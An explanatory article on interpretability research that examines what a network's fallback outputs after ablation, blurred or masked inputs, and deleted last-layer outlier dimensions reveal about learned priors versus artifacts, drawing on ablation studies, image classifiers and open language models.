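# What a model's fallback outputs after knockout reveal about its priors

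## Knockouts, fallback outputs and the meanings of "prior"

A knockout experiment removes or overwrites an internal part of a trained neural network while the network runs, and records how the output changes. Researchers also call this ablation or, borrowing from neurology, a lesion. It is one of the main tools of interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually use it to find out how much a part matters. If removing a part stops a network from doing arithmetic but leaves everything else working, the part was probably involved in arithmetic.

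The damaged network still produces output. A language model that can no longer supply the right name may produce a common word such as "the", repeat the same phrase, or answer every multiple-choice question with A. Whatever replaces the normal output is the fallback output. It sometimes reveals the network's prior, the expectation it brings to every input, because the knockout has removed what the network gets from the input. But a knockout also creates an internal state that never occurred in training, so the fallback output may correspond to nothing the network learned.

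### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and interpretability researchers like it because it is small enough to analyze in detail. Given a string of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again.

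At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). It starts as a representation of the token and its place in the text. Layer by layer, attention heads and feed-forward layers each read the stream, compute a vector of the same length and add it back in. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a head at the last position can fetch the name "John" from near the beginning. A feed-forward layer processes each position on its own. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward layer.

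Since every part adds to the stream, its final contents are a sum:

final stream = starting vector + everything the heads added + everything the feed-forward layers added

A last step rescales this sum to a standard size and turns it into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the result. With just two possible answers, A and B, and logits z_A and z_B,

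P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B))

A difference of 0 gives A a probability of 0.50, a difference of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

Softmax turns any logits into probabilities over the vocabulary, so even a badly damaged model produces tokens. A readable fallback output is therefore weak evidence that anything orderly produced it.

### Removing a part

Nobody can simply take a head out of a running model, because the later computation needs some vector in its place. A knockout is therefore always a replacement, and the researcher has to choose what to put in. Write a(x) for the vector that a part adds on input x, and M(x, v) for the model's output on x when the vector v stands in that place. The intact model is then M(x, a(x)). In much the same notation Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the standard choices:

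- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros: M(x, 0).
- Mean ablation uses the part's average over inputs X′ from some reference collection: M(x, E[a(X′)]).
- Resample ablation uses the part's value on one other input X′, which the researcher draws at random from the collection: M(x, a(X′)).

None of these replacements depends on x, so they remove everything the part computed about x. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding random noise to a(x), another common method, is only partial because a trace of the original remains. But total ablation removes the information only from that part's output. Other parts may carry copies of it, and whatever earlier parts wrote to the residual stream is still there.

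*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats a point from earlier work that the zero point is arbitrary. Setting a component's output to zero is therefore not a natural way to represent its absence. Suppose a head adds roughly the same large vector on every input, with a small variation that carries the information. The later layers were trained with that large vector always present. Zero ablation removes it along with the variation, and the rescaling step then magnifies whatever is left in the stream. The paper notes that zeros and random noise can both take the model far outside its usual range of internal states.

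Mean and resample ablation keep it closer to that range. They delete what varies across the reference collection and preserve what is constant. GPT-2 small completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John with "John", and researchers use prompts like this as a standard test called indirect object identification. The usual reference collection for the test, as Miller and colleagues describe it, fills the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A head's average over that collection no longer shows which name should come next, but it still contains whatever the head contributes to the expectation that *some* name comes next. If the damaged model then produces a name, part of the preference for names may have come from the replacement. Replacing the same head's output with its average over ordinary web text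 might give a different fallback output.

A researcher also chooses whether to overwrite the part's vector for every later part that takes it as input or for only one of them, and whether to do so at every token position or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination. They also retested several known circuits, which are subsets of parts that supposedly carry out a given task, and found that the scores for how well each circuit reproduced the full model's performance varied a great deal with the method. Those scores measure how much performance survives and don't show which wrong output replaces the right one. But since the amount of damage depends so heavily on the replacement, the content of the fallback output probably does too.

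### What "prior" can mean

In probability theory, a prior is a distribution over possible answers before one considers the evidence. People who write about damaged networks use the word in at least three senses.

A *base-rate prior*, P(y), is how often each output y occurs in the training data, regardless of the input. For a model that predicts the next token, this is the unigram distribution, the frequency of each token regardless of context. In English text, this distribution is dominated by stopwords, which are very common tokens with little meaning of their own, such as "the" or a comma. If C is the correct answer to 40 percent of a set of exam questions, the base-rate prior for that set gives C a probability of 0.40. This definition is useful because anyone with the training data can calculate the prior by counting, though they must decide which data are relevant. For example, "Paris"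 is rare in English text as a whole but fairly common among answers to questions about capital cities.

A *partial-information prior* is the model's best guess from the information s that survives the knockout, written P(y | s). If a knockout stops "France" from influencing the end of "The capital of France is" but leaves the rest of the sentence alone, a good guess would be a capital that people often write about, perhaps London. It would not be "the", although "the" is far more frequent than any city. If no information survives, P(y | s) becomes P(y), so the base-rate prior is the limiting case. Claims about partial-information priors are harder to check because the researcher has to know what survived. A researcher who can choose s freely can describe almost any fallback output as a sensible guess.

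A *trained default* is a behaviour that a model has learned to produce unless a specific signal overrides it. For example, a chat model might reply in English unless an internal component detects another language in the user's message. Knocking out that detector would make the model reply in English to everyone, even if 60 percent of the messages in training were in Spanish. The default is what the network does when the signal is absent, which need not be the most frequent behaviour in the training data. Another network could default to Spanish and have a detector for English, and the two networks would respond the same way to ordinary messages in either language.

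The senses of "prior" can coincide. English might be both a model's default language and the most frequent language in its training data, and "the" is a reasonable guess when a model has very little to go on. But evidence for one sense is not automatically evidence for another. A damaged model that always answers A may default to A even if A was not the most common answer in its training.

### The rival explanation

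All of these readings assume that the knockout removed information and that the output shows what the model does without it. The rival explanation is that the knockout created an off-distribution state, one unlike any that occurred in training, and that the output is an artifact of that state rather than something the model learned to do. Training directly improves a network's outputs only for the states that occur during training.

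Li and Janson give the most useful account of how this happens. A replacement can harm performance by *deletion*, which removes information about x, and by *spoofing*, which inserts false information. Spoofing may cause the model to process x as though it were some other input, or in a way that it never processed any training input, because the inserted information contradicts what the remaining parts carry. In the second case, later activations can become incoherent because training never regulated them.

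The name test shows the difference between deletion and spoofing. If resample ablation inserts a vector that a head computed on a sentence about Peter, the model may complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Peter". That output answers a different question, so it isn't a prior in any sense. Mean ablation inserts a blend of many names, which may not resemble the vector for any of them. Only the part of the effect that comes from deletion bears on what the model does when it lacks information, and Li and Janson estimate that this part is often the smaller one. On this test in GPT-2 small, most of the loss from zero, mean and resample ablation went away when they used optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that does the least harm. Their figures measure the size of the loss and don't settle where any particular fallback output comes from, but they make spoofing a realistic enough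 possibility that it needs to be ruled out.

An artifact still reflects training in a trivial sense, because the damaged network computes with learned weights. It can also be perfectly regular. It is an artifact because training never shaped the network to behave this way when the information is missing.

### A worked example

A knockout need not return the base rate, even when one part is solely responsible for the behavior and nothing in the model becomes incoherent. Suppose a single part writes the entire logit difference between answers A and B, and there are two equally common contexts. The intact model gives A a probability of 0.99 in one context and 0.50 in the other. Suppose also that the model is calibrated, so that answers it gives probability p are correct in a proportion p of cases. Then A is correct in (0.99 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.745 of all cases, which is the base-rate prior for A.

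The part writes a logit difference of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.60, in one context and 0 in the other. The knockouts give the following results:

| | Logit difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.07 | 0.745 |
| Zero ablation, no bias | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean ablation | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Resample ablation | 4.60 or 0, equally often | 0.99 or 0.50 |

Mean ablation overshoots the base rate because it averages logits, whereas the base rate averages probabilities. Averaging logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 1 combine to about 10 to 1, while averaging the equivalent probabilities, 0.99 and 0.5, gives 0.745, or odds of less than 3 to 1. Contexts in which the model is nearly certain therefore strongly affect the logit average and can even make the less common answer look more likely. If A gets probabilities of 0.9999, 0.20 and 0.20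 in three equally common contexts, it is correct only 47 percent of the time, yet mean ablation gives it a probability of 0.90. A researcher who took that for the base rate would conclude that the model had learned to favor A, when B is the more common answer.

The 0.50 from zero ablation is an accident of where zero happens to lie, although it looks like ignorance. A second model could have a fixed bias of 2.30 in favour of A outside the part, with the part writing +2.30 in one of the two contexts and −2.30 in the other. The totals would still be 4.60 and 0, so the two models would give identical answers on every input. But zero ablation would leave the second model's bias in place and give A a probability of 0.91. If the bias were 1.07 and the part made up the rest, zero ablation would return the base rate exactly. All these models have the same training loss. A model may well store base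 rates in a bias, but a researcher has to show that it does.

Resample ablation does best here, with probabilities that average 0.745 over many runs, though no single run gives that figure. The agreement also depends on one part doing the whole task, and real models spread most tasks over many parts. If two parts each write half of the logit difference and the researcher resamples only one, the average rises to 0.83.

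### Jackson's levels and Gregory's radio

Neurologists met the same difficulty long before artificial networks existed. The English physician John Hughlings Jackson (1835–1911) came to see the nervous system as a hierarchy of three levels that evolution had built one on top of another. According to *An Introduction to the Life and Work of John Hughlings Jackson*, he held that higher levels suppress the function of lower ones, and that disease reverses evolution, a process he called dissolution. In this view, brain damage produces two kinds of symptoms. Negative symptoms are the loss of the higher level's functions. Positive symptoms are lower-level functions that appear because the higher level no longer suppresses them, and these are "less organized, less definite and more general" than what the patient lost. Jackson presented the mature form of this view in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution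 and Dissolution of the Nervous System*, which he delivered to the Royal College of Physicians in March 1884.

In Jackson's terms, a fallback output is a positive symptom. His theory is closest to the idea of a trained default, since on both accounts the behaviour was available all along and something in the intact system kept it from appearing. His remark that released functions are more general also fits some fallback outputs fairly well, since a very common word is about as general as a response can be.

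The objection came from the British psychologist Richard Gregory. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview, he retold an argument from his first paper, which he had given at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence. Removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor was there to suppress howling. Gregory complained that neurologists reason this way whenever they see a new symptom after brain damage and conclude that the missing region had been preventing it. Removing a part creates a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

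Removing a resistor from a radio can raise its amplification so much that enough output leaks back into the input to make it howl. The howl is loud, steady and easy to recognise, but it reveals only that the circuit has a feedback path, not what the resistor was for or what the radio was built to play.

Gregory's argument is that the function of a missing part cannot be inferred from the symptom alone. Release is still possible, since a network with a real default and a real override would behave just as Jackson described. In the worked example, the model with the bias has a part that pushes A down in one context, so removing it looks like releasing a standing preference for A. In the model without the bias, the part never pushes A down. The two models are indistinguishable until someone interferes with them. A claim of release needs evidence that the suppressing signal is sometimes off in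 normal use and that the same behaviour appears when it is. A neurologist mostly has to wait for patients who happen to provide such evidence, but a researcher studying a network can put the part back and look for ordinary inputs on which it is inactive.

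## Classifiers given unfamiliar or blacked-out inputs

The simplest way to deprive a network of information is to corrupt its input and leave its parts intact. This isn't strictly a knockout, but it has much the same effect on the later layers, which must produce an answer from internal states that carry less information than usual or differ from anything in training. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Two well-known results seem to conflict. In one, classifiers' predictions drift towards the label frequencies of their training data (the base-rate prior) as the pictures become less familiar. In the other, a classifier labels a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" when some squares of the picture are painted black.

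### The best answer without looking

The first result comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Suppose a network had to give the same output f for every input. The best it could do on N training examples with labels y_1 to y_N is

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

where L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. They call f* the optimal constant solution. Their hypothesis is that a network's outputs approach f* as its inputs become less like the training data.

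The value of f* depends on the loss. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which charges −log q_k when the correct class is k and the network gave it probability q_k. If a fraction p_k of the training labels belongs to class k, a constant prediction q has an average loss of

−Σ p_k log q_k = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label frequencies, which the network cannot change. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the best constant prediction is the label frequencies. If 70 percent of the training pictures show cats and 30 percent show dogs, always predicting "70 percent cat" gives an average loss of 0.61. Always predicting 50 percent gives 0.69, and always predicting 99 percent gives 1.39.

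The constant prediction that minimizes squared error is the average label. A network that predicts both a mean and a spread should fall back on the mean and spread of all the labels. If it estimates ages from photographs, for example, it should give the average age with a wide margin of error.

A model that falls back on the best constant output can also appear cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network on pictures from ten classes to predict the reward for each of 11 actions, which were naming one of the classes or abstaining. Naming the correct class earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Without the picture, naming any given class is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is better. As the researchers added noise to the test pictures, the network's predicted rewards approached these values and it abstained more often.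 An ordinary classifier for the same pictures never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training.

### Measuring the drift

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on eight datasets, including photographs of objects and animals, medical pictures of skin, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. For unfamiliar inputs they used sketches, pictures with added noise or blur, skin pictures from patients in another country, and new subclasses of known animal classes. The networks included transformers and convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across an image.

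To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple second classifier to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability this classifier gave that the test inputs came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured how far the network's outputs were from f*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for predicted distributions and squared error for predicted rewards. For all three losses, the distance fell as the score rose.

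The measures have some weaknesses. A test set containing only red cars would score as unfamiliar because it would be easy to tell apart from a general set of cars, even if the network handled red cars well. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network had misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may explain some of the drift.

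A bigger problem is that, on balanced datasets, falling back on the base rate looks the same as producing no signal. CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures, has equal numbers in each of its ten classes, so its label frequencies are uniform. Softmax also returns a uniform distribution whenever all the logits shrink to zero. The other two losses help separate these explanations. As inputs became stranger, the networks that predicted a spread predicted a larger one, whereas shrinking outputs would have made it smaller. The predicted rewards for naming a class moved towards −3.5 instead of zero.

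### How the picture's influence fades

At each layer, a network multiplies its current vector φ(x) by a weight matrix W, adds a constant bias vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Only Wφ(x) depends on the picture. Kang and colleagues tracked how this term changed in networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10 as they rotated the digits or added noise to the pictures.

After training, W responds strongly to a limited set of directions, mostly those that familiar pictures occupy. The researchers found that as pictures became stranger, a smaller share of φ(x) lay along those directions. W responds weakly to the rest of the vector, so Wφ(x) became shorter. This shrinkage appeared in the later layers and grew from one to the next, until the biases contributed most of the output. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, showed the same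 trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

To test what the biases produce on their own, the researchers set the signal at a late layer to exactly zero, in effect a zero ablation, and ran the remaining layers. The output closely matched f* for both a classifier and a network that predicted rewards.

In the cat and dog example, suppose the bias adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of "cat". A clear picture of a dog adds −4, so the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.04. If the picture's contribution shrinks to a tenth, the probability rises to 0.61, and at zero it is 0.70. Removing the signal returns the base rate only if the bias already encodes it, as in the earlier example with answers A and B.

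Theory makes it less certain than the experiments suggest that a network's fallback output will match the base rate. For a simplified network whose only bias is at the end, Kang and colleagues proved that the learned bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias matches the base rate only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which is not guaranteed. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proves a related result for networks trained for a long time with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under its assumptions, such a network eventually maps inputs from unfamiliar classes to the zero vector. If the final layer has no bias, the network then gives every class the same probability, regardless of the label frequencies.

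There is better evidence that networks learn the constant at some point. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks approach it early in training, before they learn to tell inputs apart. For simple linear networks with bias terms, the researchers proved that this has to happen, because the average output is the strongest pattern in the data and gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first. Convolutional networks without bias terms showed the same early phase on handwritten digits, which resemble one another enough for the shared part of the images to act as a bias term. The phase disappeared when the researchers removed this overlap by placing each class of digit in a separate region of a larger image. People who spent three days learning a similar task showed a comparable early bias.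 These results don't show that every finished network still has the constant available.

### Inputs that move the answer the other way

Kang and colleagues also reported two cases where their hypothesis failed. One involved adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. A digit classifier's outputs on these were further from f* than its outputs on ordinary digits, even though the adversarial images had a higher out-of-distribution score. The classifier's internal vectors for these images were longer than usual, perhaps because the attack searches for changes that the weights respond to strongly.

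The other failure involved the network that estimated ages. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, moved them away. With more noise, the network's internal vectors grew longer and it predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles, which would explain the higher predictions.

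Some networks don't revert. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small network to calculate x² for numbers between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the output of a network built from ReLU units continues in a straight line. At x = 6 it should therefore predict about 27, while the correct answer is 36 and the best constant is about 3. They argue that reversion is typical of networks with high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers or softmax outputs. Softmax alone doesn't guarantee reversion, because it keeps each probability between 0 and 1 but can still assign nearly all the probability to one class. Earlier work that they review found that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

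### Unfamiliar questions and missing pictures

The idea of a single constant is harder to apply to language models, because they train in stages. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) finetuned Meta's Llama 2 7B, giving it a shorter second round of training, on multiple-choice questions. They first measured how well the original model could answer each question. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions that it knew little about, the finetuned model's answers approached half B and half C, which was the distribution for the unfamiliar questions rather than for the whole finetuning set.

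This is a partial-information prior, because the model can't identify the correct answer but can still detect that the question is unfamiliar. A second experiment supports this. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the finetuned model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity. The fallback changed with the labels on the unfamiliar training questions, which is strong evidence that the model learned it.

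More recent work has looked at vision-language models, which take a picture and text together. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and checked whether models answered "eagle" or "parrot". Across eleven open models they fitted

log-odds of the picture's answer = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of expectation) + c

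They measured the strength of expectation by asking the same question without a picture. Both weights were positive in all eleven models, though in one model the uncertainty interval for b included zero. In the models whose pictures they degraded at a fixed input size, answers followed the picture 20 to 48 percentage points less often under the strongest blur, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Clarity also mattered in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But the two terms explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation on new examples, so they describe a tendency and predict individual answers poorly. The answer "parrot" isn't the base rate either, since it depends on the word "pirate" in the question.

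The researchers had to blur pictures after the software resized them for the model. For some models, blurring the full-size picture had almost no effect, because shrinking it afterwards removed most of the blur. A researcher who missed this might have concluded that the model didn't need a clear picture.

Models given no picture can rely on the question to a surprising extent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark questions about images without the images. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy, and they often described pictures they had not been given. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) reports something similar for an entirely black image. The model described a man washing dishes, as the accompanying sentence had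 suggested, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

Invented medical findings don't match the frequencies expected in the general population. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans and skin photographs 200 times each, "normal" was one of the most common answers, but diseases were more common in total. The answers may still match the text that accompanies medical images, since people rarely publish or ask about unremarkable scans, but the researchers didn't compare the diagnoses with training data. They also found that GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the fallback for a missing image can depend on the prompt's wording.

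### When the mask looks like evidence

Removing only part of a picture can have a very different effect. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) progressively removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared two networks of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. For ResNet-50, they painted the squares black. ViT-S cuts a picture into squares of the same size and turns each into a token that includes its position, so the researchers could delete the tokens for the missing squares.

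In the main example, ResNet-50 correctly identified a flatworm. When the most important squares, the least important ones or a random selection were blacked out, it gave three different wrong answers: "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". The vision transformer still answered "flatworm" in two cases and "sea slug" in the third.

With half of each photograph blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These can't be base-rate guesses, because ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of pictures in each class. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, ResNet-50's new answers had little relation to its original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The transformer's answers stayed spread over the classes, and when they changed, the new answer was usually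 related to the original.

Jain and colleagues call the distortion missingness bias. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so it processes blacked-out pixels as black rather than as missing. A black square on a worm adds four sharp edges, and a picture with many such squares resembles a crossword. The network's output is reasonable for the altered picture, but it isn't what the network would predict with less information about the worm. This is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

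The networks differ both in design and in how the researchers removed the squares. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues also painted squares black for the vision transformer. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they deleted the tokens, so its design accounts for part of its advantage. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the squares missing from its training pictures also made it change its answers far less often, presumably because it had learned that black squares carry no information about the class.

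Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out parts of brain scans for a vision transformer trained to detect tumours. Its answers shifted towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible, so missing evidence doesn't justify the shift. They then trained a correction that replaces the model's logits z with Wz + b, which greatly reduced the bias and improved accuracy on blacked-out scans. Such a correction can't restore information that the logits have lost, so the logits must still have contained some evidence of the tumour, even though the mask distorted them. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias superficial for this reason, though they allow that other types of model may be harder to correct.

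### Explanations that depend on the colour of the mask

The bias matters because many tools explain a classifier's decision by hiding parts of the input. LIME, one of the most popular, hides random combinations of regions, records how the score for the original answer changes, and fits a linear model that gives each region a weight. The regions with the largest weights are the explanation. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 combinations for each picture.

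One study ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the hidden regions and compared the explanations for all 28 pairs of colours. The regions ranked most important agreed little more than random selections would have. The researchers then tested the explanations by removing those regions and counting how often the classifier changed its answer. Removing the regions LIME chose for ResNet-50 changed its answer no more often than removing regions chosen for a different network or at random. For a vision transformer with deleted tokens, removing the regions from its own explanation changed its answer most often. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with missing squares also made its explanations better than random.

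### Weaker signals and new ones

The two results are compatible because different ways of removing information can have different effects. Blur moved the age-estimating network's predictions towards the average, while impulse noise made it predict older ages. The effect depends on whether the change weakens the signal that later layers respond to or adds a new one, a distinction similar to Li and Janson's between deletion and spoofing. If the signal weakens, the answer comes from the network's biases and whatever information is left, and it may be a learned prior.

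The size of the change doesn't show which of these happened, because that depends on what the network's weights respond to. Kang and colleagues measured this by the length of the internal vectors, which fell with blur and rose with impulse noise. The same measurement on blacked-out photographs would help show how much signal the masks add. Vankadaru and DuTell used a matched control instead. Converting the unexpected object to grayscale usually made models less likely to follow the picture, but converting an equal area elsewhere shifted the difference in logits by at most 0.13. Most of the effect therefore came from weakening the relevant evidence rather than from the edit itself.

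Trying several replacements is easier but can mislead. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias in ResNet-50's answers when they filled the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour or random pixels. This consistency doesn't establish a learned default, because all of these fills leave a pattern of squares on the picture, and the network is probably responding to that pattern. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but also left some of the original picture visible. A useful set of replacements has to vary whatever the network might mistake for evidence. That is harder to identify inside a network, where a replacement is a vector of several hundred numbers and people can't see what it resembles.

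## Last-layer dimensions that favour frequent words

At the end of a language model, no later layers process a replacement vector, so it matters less what the vector resembles. After the final rescaling step, the residual stream at the current position is a vector of a few thousand numbers, or dimensions, and the model multiplies it by one last matrix to get the logits. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly how deleting a dimension changes each token's logit.

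*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied this last vector in eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In five of them, a few dimensions favour very common tokens on almost every input. This is the clearest case of a base-rate prior, or at least a rough one, with a known location in a language model.

### Deleting the outliers and deleting everything else

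The researchers took 50,000 passages of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model read the first 100 words of each passage and predicted the first token of the next word. For each model, the researchers counted a value as extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1 percent across all last-layer dimensions and passages. An outlier dimension is one whose median value is extreme, so it has an extreme value on at least half of the passages.

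Pythia-12b has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 43.0 percent of the time, and its top predictions included 7,504 different tokens. When the researchers set the 36 outlier dimensions to zero, accuracy fell to 34.3 percent and the number of different tokens rose to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 and set the other 5,084 to zero, accuracy fell to 4.7 percent and the model predicted only 195 different tokens, including "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times.

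Matched random controls gave very different results. Deleting 36 random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. When only 36 random dimensions were kept, accuracy fell below 0.1 percent, but the model still predicted about 7,250 different tokens. The collapse onto a few common words therefore depends on which dimensions are kept, not just on how many.

The first five models in this table followed the same pattern:

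| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy intact (%) | Without outliers (%) | Only outliers (%) | Different tokens, intact | Without outliers | Only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
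| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

### How close the fallback is to the base rate

Deleting the outlier dimensions weakens the link between how common a token is and how often the model predicts it. Macocco and colleagues plotted how often tokens were predicted against their frequency on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that predictions rise in proportion to frequency. Deletion lowered the slope for pythia-12b from 1.35 to 0.74, so the model went from predicting common tokens too often to predicting them too rarely. Some overprediction is normal in an intact model, because its top prediction is likely to be a common word whenever it is unsure.

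The outlier dimensions on their own only roughly reproduce the base rate. A model that had only the unigram distribution would always give the most frequent token as its top prediction. Pythia-12b gave 195 different top predictions, so its outlier dimensions must still carry some information about the passage. Some of the favoured tokens aren't especially common either. Pythia-12b predicted "D" 1,716 times, llama-8b predicted an opening parenthesis 9,293 times, and mistral-7b predicted "large" more than 1,000 times.

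With only its outlier dimensions, pythia-12b also gave correct tokens low probabilities, typically about 1 in 8,000. Guessing uniformly would give each token 1 in 50,688, while the intact model typically gave the correct token about 15 percent. The 4.7 percent accuracy is no better than one might get by always answering "the", since "the" and "a" together make up 7.5 percent of the correct answers.

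### How the other dimensions outweigh them

The last matrix, called the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token t is

logit(t) = Σ c_i × u_ti

where c_i is the value of dimension i in the last vector and u_ti is the entry for that dimension in the token's row. Because the logit is a sum, Macocco and colleagues could calculate how much of it came from the outlier dimensions and how much from the rest. When pythia-12b predicts one of the favoured tokens, its 36 outlier dimensions contribute about 5 to that token's logit, roughly as much as the other 5,084 together. An advantage of 5 multiplies a token's odds against a rival by about 150.

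The researchers tested whether the outlier dimensions favour "the" when it fits and count against it when it doesn't. They chose tokens that each model predicted equally often with and without its outlier dimensions, such as "States" in pythia-12b. Whenever pythia-12b predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still favoured "the" by about as much as usual, but the other dimensions raised the logit of "States" by even more.

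The other models with the mechanism worked the same way. In olmo2-13b, the outlier dimensions lower the logits of both favoured and other tokens, but they lower those of the favoured tokens less, which has the same effect.

Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term that favours common words, much like the accumulated biases in Kang and colleagues' image classifiers. This makes zero ablation more informative than usual, because mean ablation would keep the average value of each outlier dimension and probably most of the preference for common words.

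The large values seem to come from fixed weights in the last feed-forward layer and the final rescaling step. In pythia-12b, for example, the rescaling step also adds a learned bias vector, and 20 of that vector's 39 unusually large entries are in outlier dimensions.

### Three models that don't fit

Opt-13b has only four outlier dimensions, but their values are more extreme than those of any other model. Deleting them hardly changes the model's accuracy. When the researchers kept only these four, the model answered "I" on 46,181 of the 50,000 passages and was almost never right. Yet the four dimensions' contributions to the logit of "I" sum to almost zero.

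A model can give the same answer every time without strongly preferring it, because it outputs the token with the highest logit however small the lead. With only its outlier dimensions, opt-13b typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 36,000, close to a uniform guess among its 50,272 tokens. Macocco and colleagues suggest that "I" may be more of a default for the model than something the outlier dimensions specifically trigger. Their results don't indicate that training made it a default, though, and deleting nearly the whole vector could produce the same output as an artifact.

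This result makes it harder to identify priors by their fallback outputs. A single repeated word looks more like a pure base-rate prior than pythia-12b's 195 different words do, but the evidence for a learned mechanism is much stronger in pythia-12b. Deleting pythia-12b's outlier dimensions also changes its predictions when the rest of the model is intact, and those dimensions' contributions to the logits explain why.

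Gemma-9b resembles opt-13b. Deleting its six outlier dimensions has little effect, and they contribute almost nothing to the logit of the one token they favour, a space. Keeping only a few dimensions also limits the range of answers, whichever dimensions are kept. Four random dimensions gave about 280 different tokens in opt-13b, and six gave about 370 in gemma-9b. The outliers gave 85 in opt-13b and 79 in gemma-9b.

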